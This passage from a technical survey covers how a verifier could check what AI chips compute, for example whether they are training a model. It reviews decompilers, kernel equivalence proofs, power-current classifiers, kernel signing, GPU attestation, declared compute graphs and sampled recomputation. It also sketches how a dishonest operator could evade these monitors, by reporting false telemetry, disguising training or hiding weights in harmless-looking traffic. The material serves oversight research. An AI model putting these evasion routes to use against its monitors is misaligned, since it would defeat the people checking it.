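Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 models. It identified 99.2 percent of operators in TVM's programs and 97.6 percent in GLOW's. Some errors needed manual correction. For example, one program averaged over squares of 13 by 13 numbers, which appeared in the code as a multiplication by 0.00591716, or 1/169. GPT-4o concluded that the squares were 17 by 17. After such corrections, the 88 recovered models in ordinary precision gave practically the same outputs as the originals. For eight models in reduced precision, the recovered version gave the original's top answer 72 percent of the time on average.

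| Decompiler | Handles optimized code | Processors | Handles reduced precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | No | Several types | No |
| BTD | Yes | x86 only | No |
| Neuroscope (2025) | No | Several types | No |
| NeuroDeX | Yes | x86 and Arm | Approximately |

Results depend heavily on the quality of the language model. On GLOW's programs, the small GPT-4o mini identified only about a third of operators, while GPT-4.1 identified at least 97 percent. These models are now old, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

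These decompilers reach the model rung because they recover a full graph with its weights. But most of the 12 models classified images, none was a language model, and the largest had 138 million weights. Li and colleagues explain that developers don't normally compile a language model into a single file. Inference software loads the weights separately, and attention breaks up into several simpler operators.

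The third step of NeuroDeX also assumes that every part of the model runs on any input. That is true of these image models, but an observer of a mixture-of-experts model would need many inputs to find all the experts.

The decompilers in the table don't accept GPU kernels, and they work on finished models, so they can't show how a developer trained one. Li and colleagues also assume that a standard compiler produced the program in the usual way, which again limits the results to the weak gap.

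CuLifter reads GPU kernels but doesn't identify the operators they implement. NeuroDeX does identify operators, but only in CPU code. A natural way to combine them would be to give CuLifter's output to a language model and ask which operator the kernel implements, but neither team has tried this.

### Comparing the compiled form with a declared model

The top-down route is easier in one respect, because the verifier has a specific claim to check. Software engineers have developed similar checks to prove that a model split across many chips still calculates the same thing as the original, because a mistake in splitting it can spoil training without causing an error message.

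Suppose two accelerators share the widening layer Y = XW. The first receives the left half of X's columns (X₁) and the top half of W's rows (W₁), and the second receives the rest (X₂ and W₂). Each multiplies its two pieces, and they then add their results in a step called all-reduce. The answer is correct because XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) automates this reasoning. The checker puts the single-device graph and the distributed graph into one data structure and repeatedly applies rules such as the equation above. Whenever a rule shows two expressions are equal, the checker merges them. If the final outputs of the two graphs merge, the graphs are equivalent. Otherwise, the checker highlights the parts it could not match, though it may only have lacked the right rule. *Verify Implementation Equivalence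 of Large Models* (2026) tries to reduce that problem by discovering rules during the check. It compares versions of the same model written in different frameworks.

It also describes two systems for checking distributed training, TrainVerify and TTrace. TrainVerify, from 2025, assumes that a description of the model is correct and proves that a distributed training plan is mathematically equivalent to it. To handle the largest models, it checks the plan in stages and uses smaller arrays. TTrace instead tests the distributed version by comparing its intermediate arrays with those of a trusted version and judging whether the differences are too large to be rounding errors.

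TrainVerify and the graph checkers work on models, graphs and plans on the host computer. A verifier could use them to confirm that the prover's plan matches its declared model, but the chips might run something else. These tools therefore address the weak gap.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of proof to kernels in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*. Their program, Volta, tries to prove that an optimized kernel calculates the same function as a simple reference kernel for every valid input. It runs both kernels with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for each output, then checks whether the formulas are equal.

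One of their examples is softmax on four numbers, x₀ to x₃. The simple kernel divides each e^(xᵢ) by the sum of all four exponentials. The optimized kernel uses the running maximum from FlashAttention. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the largest of the first two, three and four numbers, its outputs are e^(xᵢ − M₃) / D, where

D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁)) e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

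Multiplying out the brackets cancels M₁ and M₂, leaving D = e^(−M₃) (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)). The factor e^(−M₃) then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the two kernels agree. Volta's final comparison of formulas took less than three minutes in every test. The tests included matrix multiplication, convolution (the main operator in many image models) and attention.

The proof treats numbers as exact. Real kernels round them, so an optimized kernel almost never matches a simple one bit for bit, and engineers who test kernels have to tolerate small differences. Their tests might therefore overlook a fault that Volta would detect, such as the omission of a step that limits extreme values.

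Like other tools that work around Rice's theorem, Volta restricts the programs it accepts. The number of threads, the array sizes, the memory addresses and every value that decides a branch must be known in advance, so a megakernel that reads its tasks from memory might not qualify. Volta also can't handle kernels in which some threads prepare data while others use it, without all of them stopping at a common barrier. Many of the fastest kernels for recent chips work this way.

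Within these limits, Volta comes closer to bridging the strong gap than the other code-reading tools do. The proof does not depend on who wrote the kernel, so it would be just as valid for code from an AI agent or a dishonest prover. The verifier also doesn't have to repeat the prover's autotuning, because any kernel that computes the right function will pass. This would solve much of the problem of unfamiliar kernels.

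However, the proof covers one pair of kernels at a time, in PTX, a documented language that Nvidia's tools translate into machine code. The verifier would have to check that translation and establish which kernels ran on which data. It would also need the data flow to tell a weight gradient from an inference step. A full top-down check would have to connect the declared model to the distributed plan, the plan to the kernels, and the kernels to the log. TrainVerify and Volta each cover part of this chain, but nobody has joined the parts.

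### Measuring how busy a chip is

The simplest physical measurement shows only how hard an accelerator is working. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose sending the accelerator puzzles and timing its answers. One puzzle is to multiply large random matrices. A verifier who knows how long this takes an idle H100 can infer from a late answer that the chip was busy with something else. Other puzzles require long sequential calculations or test whether certain data is in the accelerator's own memory.

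The verifier doesn't have to trust the host or the chip, which is the setting of the strong gap. But Monfared and colleagues don't claim that the method fully resists a determined opponent, and they describe the measurements as indicators of use, not proofs. Even a perfect version would fall below the ladder's lowest rung, because a chip can be equally busy training a chatbot or simulating the weather.

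### Recognising training from the power supply

Accelerators also report their own power use, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses these readings, called telemetry, to recognise AI training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU. This works well if the operator is honest. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator controls the software that collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could report false values.

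Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field of the current, and a verifier can supply its own. They sampled the field 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. The recordings include 170 traces of inference and 510 of training from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Another 250 traces came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

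Gargiulo and Kulp calculated 30 features from each trace, mostly about how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. The features do not depend on the overall strength of the signal. A classifier first labelled each trace as AI work or not, and then labelled the AI work as training or inference. They always tested it on language models whose traces they had not used to fit it.

The classifier was right 97 percent of the time. Training was the largest category, and labeling every trace "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The F1 score, averaged equally over the three categories, was 0.955, so the high accuracy does not come from the largest category alone.

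Training is recognisable mainly by the optimizer update, when the software adjusts the weights. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic speed does, so the current drops briefly. Every training trace contained at least one complete update, so a verifier would need traces at least as long as one training step, which may take more than five seconds for a very large model.

An error rate of 3 percent is also substantial for continuous monitoring. A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so the classifier would mislabel about 500 of them on every chip if it performed equally well in practice. The verifier could look for consistent results over many windows, but this helps only if the errors are not concentrated in particular workloads.

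Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings of a small language model on an H200. One classifier labelled every window of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prefill windows. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training does, whereas writing an answer mostly keeps the memory busy. A classifier can do well on unseen models and still fail on an ordinary kind of inference that the examples it learned from did not represent.

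### Checking for departures from declared work

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be hard to classify a rival state's workloads from measurements such as power. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then record correctly labelled examples on the same chips. They also suggested recording only the permitted workloads and looking for departures from them.

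Kimpson tested this second idea with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data at random, and used no examples of training. A window unlike the others tends to be isolated after a few divisions, so it receives a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 95 percent of windows in a separate recording of declared work scored below it.

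The detector flagged every window of ordinary training in the development recordings. On a later test day it flagged 0.6 percent of windows during inference, when the model was writing answers, and 0.1 percent of idle windows. Kimpson then set the monitor to raise an alarm only when three windows out of five were flagged, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference, though, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

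| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The chip's own telemetry | Supply current | Supply current |
| Accelerators | Nine types | One H200 | One H200 |
| Length of a window | 5 to 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Examples for fitting | Labelled training and other work | Labelled training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
| Question it answers | Is this training? | Is this training, inference or neither? | Is this the declared work? |

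An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which isn't necessarily training. Work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that calculated updates to a model and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't show that anybody produced a trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

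The method depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When the recordings left out the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the chip's idle time. That failure is easy to notice, but with other faults in the recordings, the monitor missed training and raised no alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor on known training. The recordings should also span several days, because a detector fitted to a few minutes of inference flagged 29 percent of the inference from other days, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the same run.

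Kimpson used one model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. An operator that serves many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work. The margin was already narrow in this test, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scoring between 0.66 and 0.71.

When training was deliberately disguised, the three studies' detectors usually still caught most of it, but they performed much worse in some tests. The results are therefore good evidence about the weak gap but only preliminary evidence about the strong one. Using the verifier's own probe makes the current measurement more trustworthy, but the prover still chooses the work that produces the current.

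### A category of work and the identity of a model

The classifiers in the telemetry and electrical-current studies can detect that a chip is training a model without identifying any kernels or operators. But they can't identify which model it is, where its starting weights came from or what data it is being trained on, and they don't count operations.

Even so, a reliable category would help a verifier check a compute threshold. A training run of 10^24 operations, the cap in the draft treaty, would fill at least 200 million five-second windows on H100s. If a verifier could trust the labels and found fewer training windows than that across all of a prover's chips, those chips could not have completed such a run. If the verifier found more, the windows might belong to one large model or to hundreds of small ones, and the verifier could not tell which from the current.

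Physical signals can carry much more detail than these classifiers use. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from such signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts in mixture-of-experts models. A verifier might welcome a measurement that revealed facts about the model itself, but the prover would have good reason to refuse it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, and that their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements. A probe could therefore record much less than theirs did and still distinguish training from inference, although nobody has yet shown how much private information would remain in the low-frequency signal.

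## Does signing or approving kernels show what they are used for?

Working out what a kernel calculates takes effort, but a verifier only has to do it once per kernel and can then recognise the kernel by its hash. Patagonix used this idea to identify programs inside virtual machines, and several groups have proposed similar checks for accelerators.

Code signing can enforce the result. Someone examines a compiled kernel and signs its hash with a private key. The device, or the software that loads kernels onto it, holds the matching public key. Before the kernel runs, it recalculates the hash and blocks the kernel if the signature doesn't match. Alternatively, it can let every kernel run and log the hashes.

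Red Hat built a kernel-signing extension for Triton, which caches compiled kernels on the host and reloads them without checking whether anyone has altered them. Red Hat worried that a damaged file could disrupt a long computation. With the extension, the user runs the program at small scale to generate the kernels, tests them, copies them to a separate folder and signs them. In a demonstration, Red Hat replaced a signed kernel with random bytes, and Triton stopped with the error "Invalid signature".

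The signature shows that the file has not changed since the key's owner approved it. That is enough for a company protecting its own work. But if a prover signs its own kernels, a verifier learns only that the prover approved them, so the verifier would need a say in what gets signed. (Who should hold the keys depends on which layer does the checking.)

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard meant to protect AI developers from the most capable state hackers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose signing on a larger scale. Accelerators with access to the most sensitive weights would have to check a signature on all code, including compiled operators, before running it. Thiergart and colleagues note that code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips currently depends on a protected environment on the CPU and is not under the accelerator's own control.

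### What a GPU's attestation covers

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, which isolates their memory from the host and encrypts traffic with the CPU. Before sending sensitive data, a customer can ask the GPU for an attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of this mode, explains the procedure. Each GPU contains a secret key from the factory, and a chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The customer's software compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

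Nvidia lists six kinds of measured item: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after start-up, runtime states, microcode that the driver loads, and signed proprietary data. Nvidia produces the reference values when it builds the driver and firmware, so even those for runtime states can't include a kernel that a developer compiles afterwards. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a customer gets back, including the GPU's model, the driver version and whether debugging is on. None of them identifies a kernel or a workload.

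Even the driver is only partly covered. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports loading a modified driver and still passing the check. The reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

The CPU can fill some of these gaps. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for confidential virtual machines in which the CPU hashes the firmware, operating-system kernel and other software before the machine starts. The system then accepts only container images (program packages) whose hashes are on a signed list. If an image includes compiled accelerator kernels, its hash covers them too, but weights and even proprietary code can arrive later.

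| Item | GPU's attestation | CPU's measurements and list of packages |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the GPU | Yes | No |
| The GPU's firmware and confidential mode | Yes | Only firmware files stored with the driver |
| Driver | Its version and the firmware it loads | Yes, if it is in the measured software |
| Kernels stored in a program package | No | Yes, as files |
| Kernels compiled later | No | No |
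| Weights loaded later | No | No |

Confidential mode protects kernels on their way to the GPU, which decrypts them and checks that nobody has tampered with them in transit (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). This protection applies to any kernel the customer sends. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), users can run their own kernels on a confidential GPU without changing their applications. Nvidia's operations guide (2025) describes a "ready-state" that records whether the system has passed attestation, which checks the platform, not each kernel.

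Confidential mode also works for both training and inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran both on the same machine. The protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent. They also note that the mode disables kernel profiling to stop profilers from leaking protected data. An attested GPU may therefore be harder to observe than an ordinary one.

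### Proving that a kernel stays within its memory

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks kernels by analysing them instead of looking them up on a list. It lets applications that don't trust each other share an AMD graphics chip. Before a kernel runs, a validator reads its machine code and tries to prove that the kernel can access only the memory its application is allowed to use.

One example kernel fills an array with a fixed value. It has 128 groups of 256 threads, and each thread writes a 4-byte number at this address:

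base + 4 × (256 × group + thread)

The groups are numbered from 0 to 127 and the threads from 0 to 255, so the last number starts 131,068 bytes after the base address. The kernel is safe if at least 131,072 bytes of permitted memory follow the base address. The validator derives the formula from the machine code once, and a security monitor checks the actual base address at every launch.

The validator can't settle cases where the address depends on other data, as in `a[b[i]]`, so developers have to add a check to the kernel. Mai and colleagues tested 149 kernels from 23 applications, including inference with the language model BERT and fine-tuning of GPT-2. Matrix multiplication needed no added checks because it reads and writes memory in a regular pattern. The GPT-2 program needed some for kernels that sort gradients, but these took less than 0.02 percent of the running time.

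Validating all the kernels in the GPT-2 program took 162 milliseconds, and this happens only when the program loads. BERT ran 2 percent slower than normal, and the GPT-2 program did not slow down. An image-processing program slowed the most, by 27 percent, mostly because of how Honeycomb handles memory transfers. Mai and colleagues found it harder to make PyTorch use the validated kernels than to validate them.

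Honeycomb is useful against the strong semantic gap because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the kernel's author, though it does rely on AMD's confidential virtual machines to protect the monitors. But it proves only confinement, meaning that a kernel stays within its own memory. Training and inference kernels can both do this, so the validator correctly accepted both.

### Checking the path that a program takes

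A kernel can be genuine when it is loaded and still misbehave later. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, developed a way to attest GPU code without special hardware. It confirms that a kernel is unmodified before it starts, but a bug in that kernel could still let malicious input send it to the wrong instructions. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, try to detect this by recording the path that the code takes. Their method has four steps:

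1. On a trusted machine, WarpGuard hashes each kernel and maps the permitted jumps between short stretches of its code.
2. For each place where the CPU program launches a kernel, a policy lists the permitted kernel hashes and numbers of threads.
3. While the program runs, added code records each stretch that the GPU enters. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that usually execute the same instruction, so one record can cover a whole group.
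4. A checking program compares the records with the map and the policies.

WarpGuard detected a published attack that Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced on a small Nvidia computer for robots. The prototype does not yet implement the full design. It collects the CPU's path but does not check it, and it prints a list of launches for a person to compare with the policies.

Eight AI inference programs, mostly for images, ran 15.5 to 120 times slower with WarpGuard's full recording. They ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only the start of each function on the GPU. On a set of general scientific benchmarks, the average slowdown was 39.3 times with full recording and 26.7 times with only function starts recorded.

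The recording overhead would be prohibitive for large-scale training, though Lindenmeier and colleagues describe it as moderate. At 39.3 times the normal duration, a 12-day training run would take about 470 days. These figures may be too high, since the benchmarks were designed for servers and most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware support could greatly reduce it.

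WarpGuard also relies on the operating system, the driver and Nvidia's CUDA software being trustworthy. This is reasonable for a robot whose owner fears an outside attacker, but a prover controls all three in its own data centre.

### One approved kernel, many uses

If all these checks worked perfectly, a verifier would know that a genuine matrix multiplication kernel had stayed within its memory, followed a permitted path and multiplied an 8,192-by-4,096 array by a 4,096-by-16,384 array. The second array could still hold weights from a chatbot or from a model of viral genomes. The kernel's hash would be the same either way because the weights are not part of the kernel.

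This flexibility is normal in AI software. Mai and colleagues found that many of the kernels in their neural networks were general library functions that take the size and shape of the data as arguments. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates a language model without containing one. It has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and makes about 181 launches per step, mostly of genuine routines from Nvidia's cuBLAS library. Checking its kernels against an approved list would give no grounds for rejecting it.

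WarpGuard's policies for each launch site come closer to identifying a use. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports no obstacle. If the two models use different kernels, the policy exposes the switch. But if they differ only in their weights, they can use the same kernels, paths and numbers of threads.

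A verifier could go further and approve every launch separately. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) does this for a small matrix multiplication accelerator. Each 96-byte job contains three addresses, three sizes, some control settings and a start command. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator checks the whole job before releasing any of it, and never releases the same job twice. In a test with a language model that sends 210 jobs per pass, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to each start.

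El-Hadedy points out that even fixing the addresses in a job does not stop someone from changing the data stored there. The authority would also need some other way to decide which jobs to approve, because it could infer little about a job's purpose from 96 bytes of addresses and sizes.

A verifier could check a hash of the weights as well as the kernels. This would work well for inference, where the weights stay the same and the verifier might already have tested them. The hash would still not show what the model is being used for, because, as Scher and Thiergart note, the same model can answer questions about sports or cybersecurity with very similar chip activity. In training, the weights change at every step, so nobody can list their hashes in advance. The verifier would also need to know which part of memory holds the weights. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover declare this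 location when it loads a workload.

### Are specialised kernels more revealing?

Matrix multiplication is an unusually general operation, so one might object that other kernels reveal more. The best example is the optimizer update. A common optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient (m) and of the squared gradient (v). Apart from a small correction in the early steps, it updates a weight W with gradient g as follows:

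- m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- W′ = W − ηm′ / (√v′ + ε)

The other symbols are settings that the developer chooses. Inference does not ordinarily require this calculation, so a kernel built for it is strong evidence that a chip is training something. A verifier could therefore use a log of kernel hashes to distinguish many honest training runs from inference. The log would be more specific than a measurement of electrical current because it would identify the exact kernel.

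However, Adam can train both weather models and chatbots, so the kernel's presence doesn't show which kind of model is being trained. Its absence is even weaker evidence, because PyTorch can carry out the same update as a series of general operations, such as multiplication, addition and square roots, each with its own kernel. These kernels also have many uses outside training.

The specialised part is also a tiny fraction of the arithmetic. Adam needs about a dozen operations per weight, or about 0.8 billion for the 67 million weights in the widening layer. The three matrix multiplications that train this layer on one batch take 3.3 trillion operations. More than 99.9 percent of the arithmetic can therefore run in kernels that are just as useful for inference.

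A list of approved kernels would be more informative if it contained only specialised ones. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually approved operations to leak data. They suggest checking the order of operations, or allowing only fused kernels that are safe both alone and in combination. A verifier could adapt the second idea to a ban on training by refusing general matrix multiplication. It would instead approve a few megakernels that run one model architecture and cannot change its weights.

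Such a chip could still run any weights that fit the architecture, but it would be useful for enforcing a rule against training, which doesn't require the verifier to know which model is running. The verifier would have to prove that no combination of the approved kernels could train a model, and the developer would need new approvals for each architecture. That might be acceptable in a data centre that only serves a few finished models, but it would severely restrict a research cluster.

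### Keeping the list up to date

Any list of approved kernels would be long, and just-in-time compilation would keep adding to it.

Red Hat's system cannot sign kernels as Triton compiles them. The cached files contain their own location, so moving them to the signed folder changes their contents and would invalidate an earlier signature. If a kernel is missing from the signed folder, the example configuration lets Triton compile a new one and run it unsigned, which a verifier would have to forbid. Programs such as PyTorch and vLLM also keep their own caches, which bypass the signature check after the first load. WarpGuard does not cover kernels compiled at run time.

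A company that serves the same model for months could compile and approve everything in advance. This is harder for researchers, who may change a model several times a day. Scher and Thiergart expect a similar burden for a list of approved patterns of chip activity, because inspectors would need access to the code to update the list whenever a new type of workload appeared.

Approving the compiler instead of each kernel would require fewer approvals. A confidential virtual machine could run the approved compiler and sign its output. The signature would show that the approved compiler produced the kernel but not what the kernel is used for, because a compiler translates whatever program it receives, including one for prohibited training.

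Automatic analysis is more promising for unfamiliar kernels. Honeycomb's validator is fast enough to check new kernels as a program loads, although developers must supply conditions on the kernels' arguments. Volta, the equivalence checker described earlier, could let a verifier approve mathematical functions instead of binaries. The list of approved items would be much shorter, because a function such as softmax is the same on every chip. But even without Volta's current limits, proving that a kernel calculates softmax wouldn't show which model uses it.

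The verifier also has to decide what happens when a kernel is not on the list. Blocking it gives the strongest control but would often interrupt honest work. Logging its hash lets the work continue, and inspectors could examine the kernel later if the prover had to keep a copy and the log was complete.

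## Can the prover declare the meaning and the hardware check it?

Even with a list of approved kernels, the verifier has to work out what each kernel is for, which the prover already knows. The verifier could instead ask the prover to state what the workload is, and then look for evidence that the statement is false. Paraverification applied this idea to operating systems, and Kimpson applied it to a chip's electrical current. More detailed declarations could cover models, data and even single operations, but they are of little use unless a false one is likely to fail a check.

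### A certificate for each workload

Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol for clusters whose AI chips and CPUs have secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting with unapproved firmware or operating-system software. The chips sign certificates that describe how the prover produced its models and outputs. The protocol has four steps:

1. When the prover loads a workload, it declares in a fixed format whether the workload is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the approved software can read it on the CPUs.
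2. The approved software tests these claims against the code and against the data that moves through the cluster. In training, for example, the weights are involved in the all-reduce steps that combine results from many chips, and they are the main output at the end.
3. The software checks that the models, data and code have the properties that a rule requires, for instance by running a safety evaluation.
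4. The verifier confirms that no certificate is missing.

Baker and colleagues warn against treating whatever enters the cluster as the data and whatever leaves it as the model, because a prover could encode the real weights or data in inputs or outputs that look harmless. Synthetic training data may also never enter from outside. The software therefore has to establish what the cluster uses internally as weights and data, which they list as an open research problem.

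The checks need not expose the prover's secrets, because the verifier might receive only a pass or a fail. The approved software could run the checks on the cluster, or sign a log that the verifier tests later on machines secured by both parties. But later testing requires the prover to keep training data or users' prompts, which may include medical records or classified documents. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is privacy. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or storing only a small sample, which the verifier would choose by hash without seeing the contents.

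Each chip could keep a running count of the certificates it has signed, in storage that only lets the count increase, so that the verifier can tell if any are missing. Alternatively, the verifier could check that the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One of their formulas estimates the running time by dividing the declared operations by the chip's peak rate and by the share of that peak that a well-run cluster achieves.

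Suppose a prover declares a training run of 10^24 operations on 1,000 H100s, and the verifier assumes that good software reaches half the chips' peak rate. The run should take about 562,000 chip-hours, or 23 days. If the chips were busy for 30 days, 22 percent of their time is unexplained. The prover may have hidden other computation, or may have declared everything honestly but reached only 39 percent of the peak rate. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest provers become as efficient as the formula assumes.

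### Declaring every operation

A certificate describes a whole workload. Petrie and Aarne propose a much more detailed declaration, in which the prover lists every mathematical operation and every transfer of data between chips, which together form a compute graph. A guarantee processor, a small, auditable processor attached to the accelerator, would check the list and apply the rules to it.

The entry for the widening layer might read: multiply the 8,192-by-4,096 array at this address by the 4,096-by-16,384 array at a second address, in 16-bit numbers, and write the result to a third. It would leave out tile sizes and instructions, so the same entry would describe a kernel for an H100, a kernel for a B200 or a new kernel written by an AI agent. This removes much of the variety that makes kernels hard to recognise.

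The prover could supply the graph in two ways. A static declaration describes the whole computation in advance, so the guarantee processor can reject a forbidden workload before it starts. This suits a model that performs the same steps on every input, but not a mixture-of-experts model, because nobody knows beforehand which experts each token will use. CUDA Graphs, Nvidia's replay feature, has a similar limitation. According to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), it works for static sequences but cannot capture decisions that a language model's software makes while generating text.

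With a dynamic declaration, the prover reports each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor tests the growing graph at intervals. This graph can handle data-dependent choices, like the logs that avoid the problem of Rice's theorem. Petrie and Aarne recommend this version for ambitious research, though it rules out inspecting the entire workload in advance.

Developers are unlikely to accept writing such lists by hand. Petrie and Aarne want tools that translate kernels into declarations automatically. They estimate that these tools would take about 4 person-years to build, on top of 20 for the description language and its checks. This translation should be easier than the bottom-up analysis a verifier would have to do, because the prover has the source code. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's translator, since a wrong entry should fail when the guarantee processor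 checks it. They suggest that the whole system should add roughly 1 or 2 percent to costs at most in typical cases, or 5 percent if regulations require it.

### Recomputing a random sample

If the guarantee processor can trust the accelerator to follow its instructions, it can read the kernels and accept them as an accurate record of the work. If it can't, Petrie and Aarne suggest that it recompute a random part of each result and compare the values.

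Checking a matrix multiplication this way takes little arithmetic. Each of the 134 million numbers in the widening layer's result depends on one row of the input and one column of the weights. Recomputing 1,000 of them takes about 8 million operations, less than 0.001 percent of the 1.1 trillion in the full multiplication, although the guarantee processor also has to read about 16 MB of rows and columns. If the declared operation was completely different from the real one, recomputing a handful of numbers would reveal it. If only one number in a thousand was wrong, a sample of 1,000 would include no wrong numbers 37 percent of the time.

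The guarantee processor could also check only some of the operations. If a prover misdeclares 500 operations and each has a 1 percent chance of being checked, the probability of missing all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. This assumes that a check always exposes a false entry, the choices are independent and the prover can't predict them. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell chip. If it repeated whole operations at that rate, it could check 1 in 192, or about 0.5 percent, and the probability of missing all 500 would rise to about 7 percent.

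The odds are far better for a large violation. A training run of 10^24 operations contains about 900 billion multiplications the size of the widening layer. Even if the guarantee processor checked only one in a billion, it would check about 900 of them.

However, sampling can expose only false entries on the list, not operations that the prover left off it. Showing that the list is complete requires something else, such as compute accounting or a record of the cluster's traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving the data centre, and the prover must later show that its declared workloads correspond to those hashes. The method does not address whether those workloads comply with a rule. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) studies how much undeclared work could hide behind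 a given power reading, but it has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter alone can't check this as sampling can.

Recomputation requires more work when kernels are fused. FlashAttention never writes its scores to main memory. With 8,192 tokens, the guarantee processor would have to read all the keys and values for a head, about 4 MB, and recalculate the scores to check one row of that head's output. A megakernel that runs an entire model might leave only the final output to compare, unless the developer saved some intermediate arrays.

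Because software reuses memory, the guarantee processor also has to read a kernel's inputs before a later kernel overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that poorly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, while strict timing could rule out asynchronous techniques that developers use for speed.

A verifier can also re-run much larger pieces of work. Baker and colleagues describe repeating the training between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and comparing the result with the later one. A match shows that the declared code and data can produce the later checkpoint, but not that the prover obtained it that way. They therefore propose constraints that make an invented history hard to construct, such as requiring the initial weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, and each checkpoint to show signs of having memorised the most recent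 training data. These constraints have had only limited testing, and a random data order doesn't fit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it learns.

### Checking without seeing the numbers

Whoever recomputes a result needs its inputs, which may include secret weights. A guarantee processor can keep them inside the prover's data centre, but both parties must trust that processor. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust. The prover first commits to its weights with a short fingerprint, then proves mathematically that a specified computation on those weights gave a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

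*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how long these proofs take. On an Nvidia A100, one system takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could process those tokens in about 0.2 seconds at its peak rate. Proving a single step of adapter training takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step. The proofs are slow in large part because they must account for every intermediate value, in a kind of integer arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

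The overhead of proving is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. A verifier could reduce the total overhead further by demanding proofs for only a random sample of the work. A proof can replace the recomputation, but the two parties must still first write down exactly what the computation is.

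### When honest results don't match

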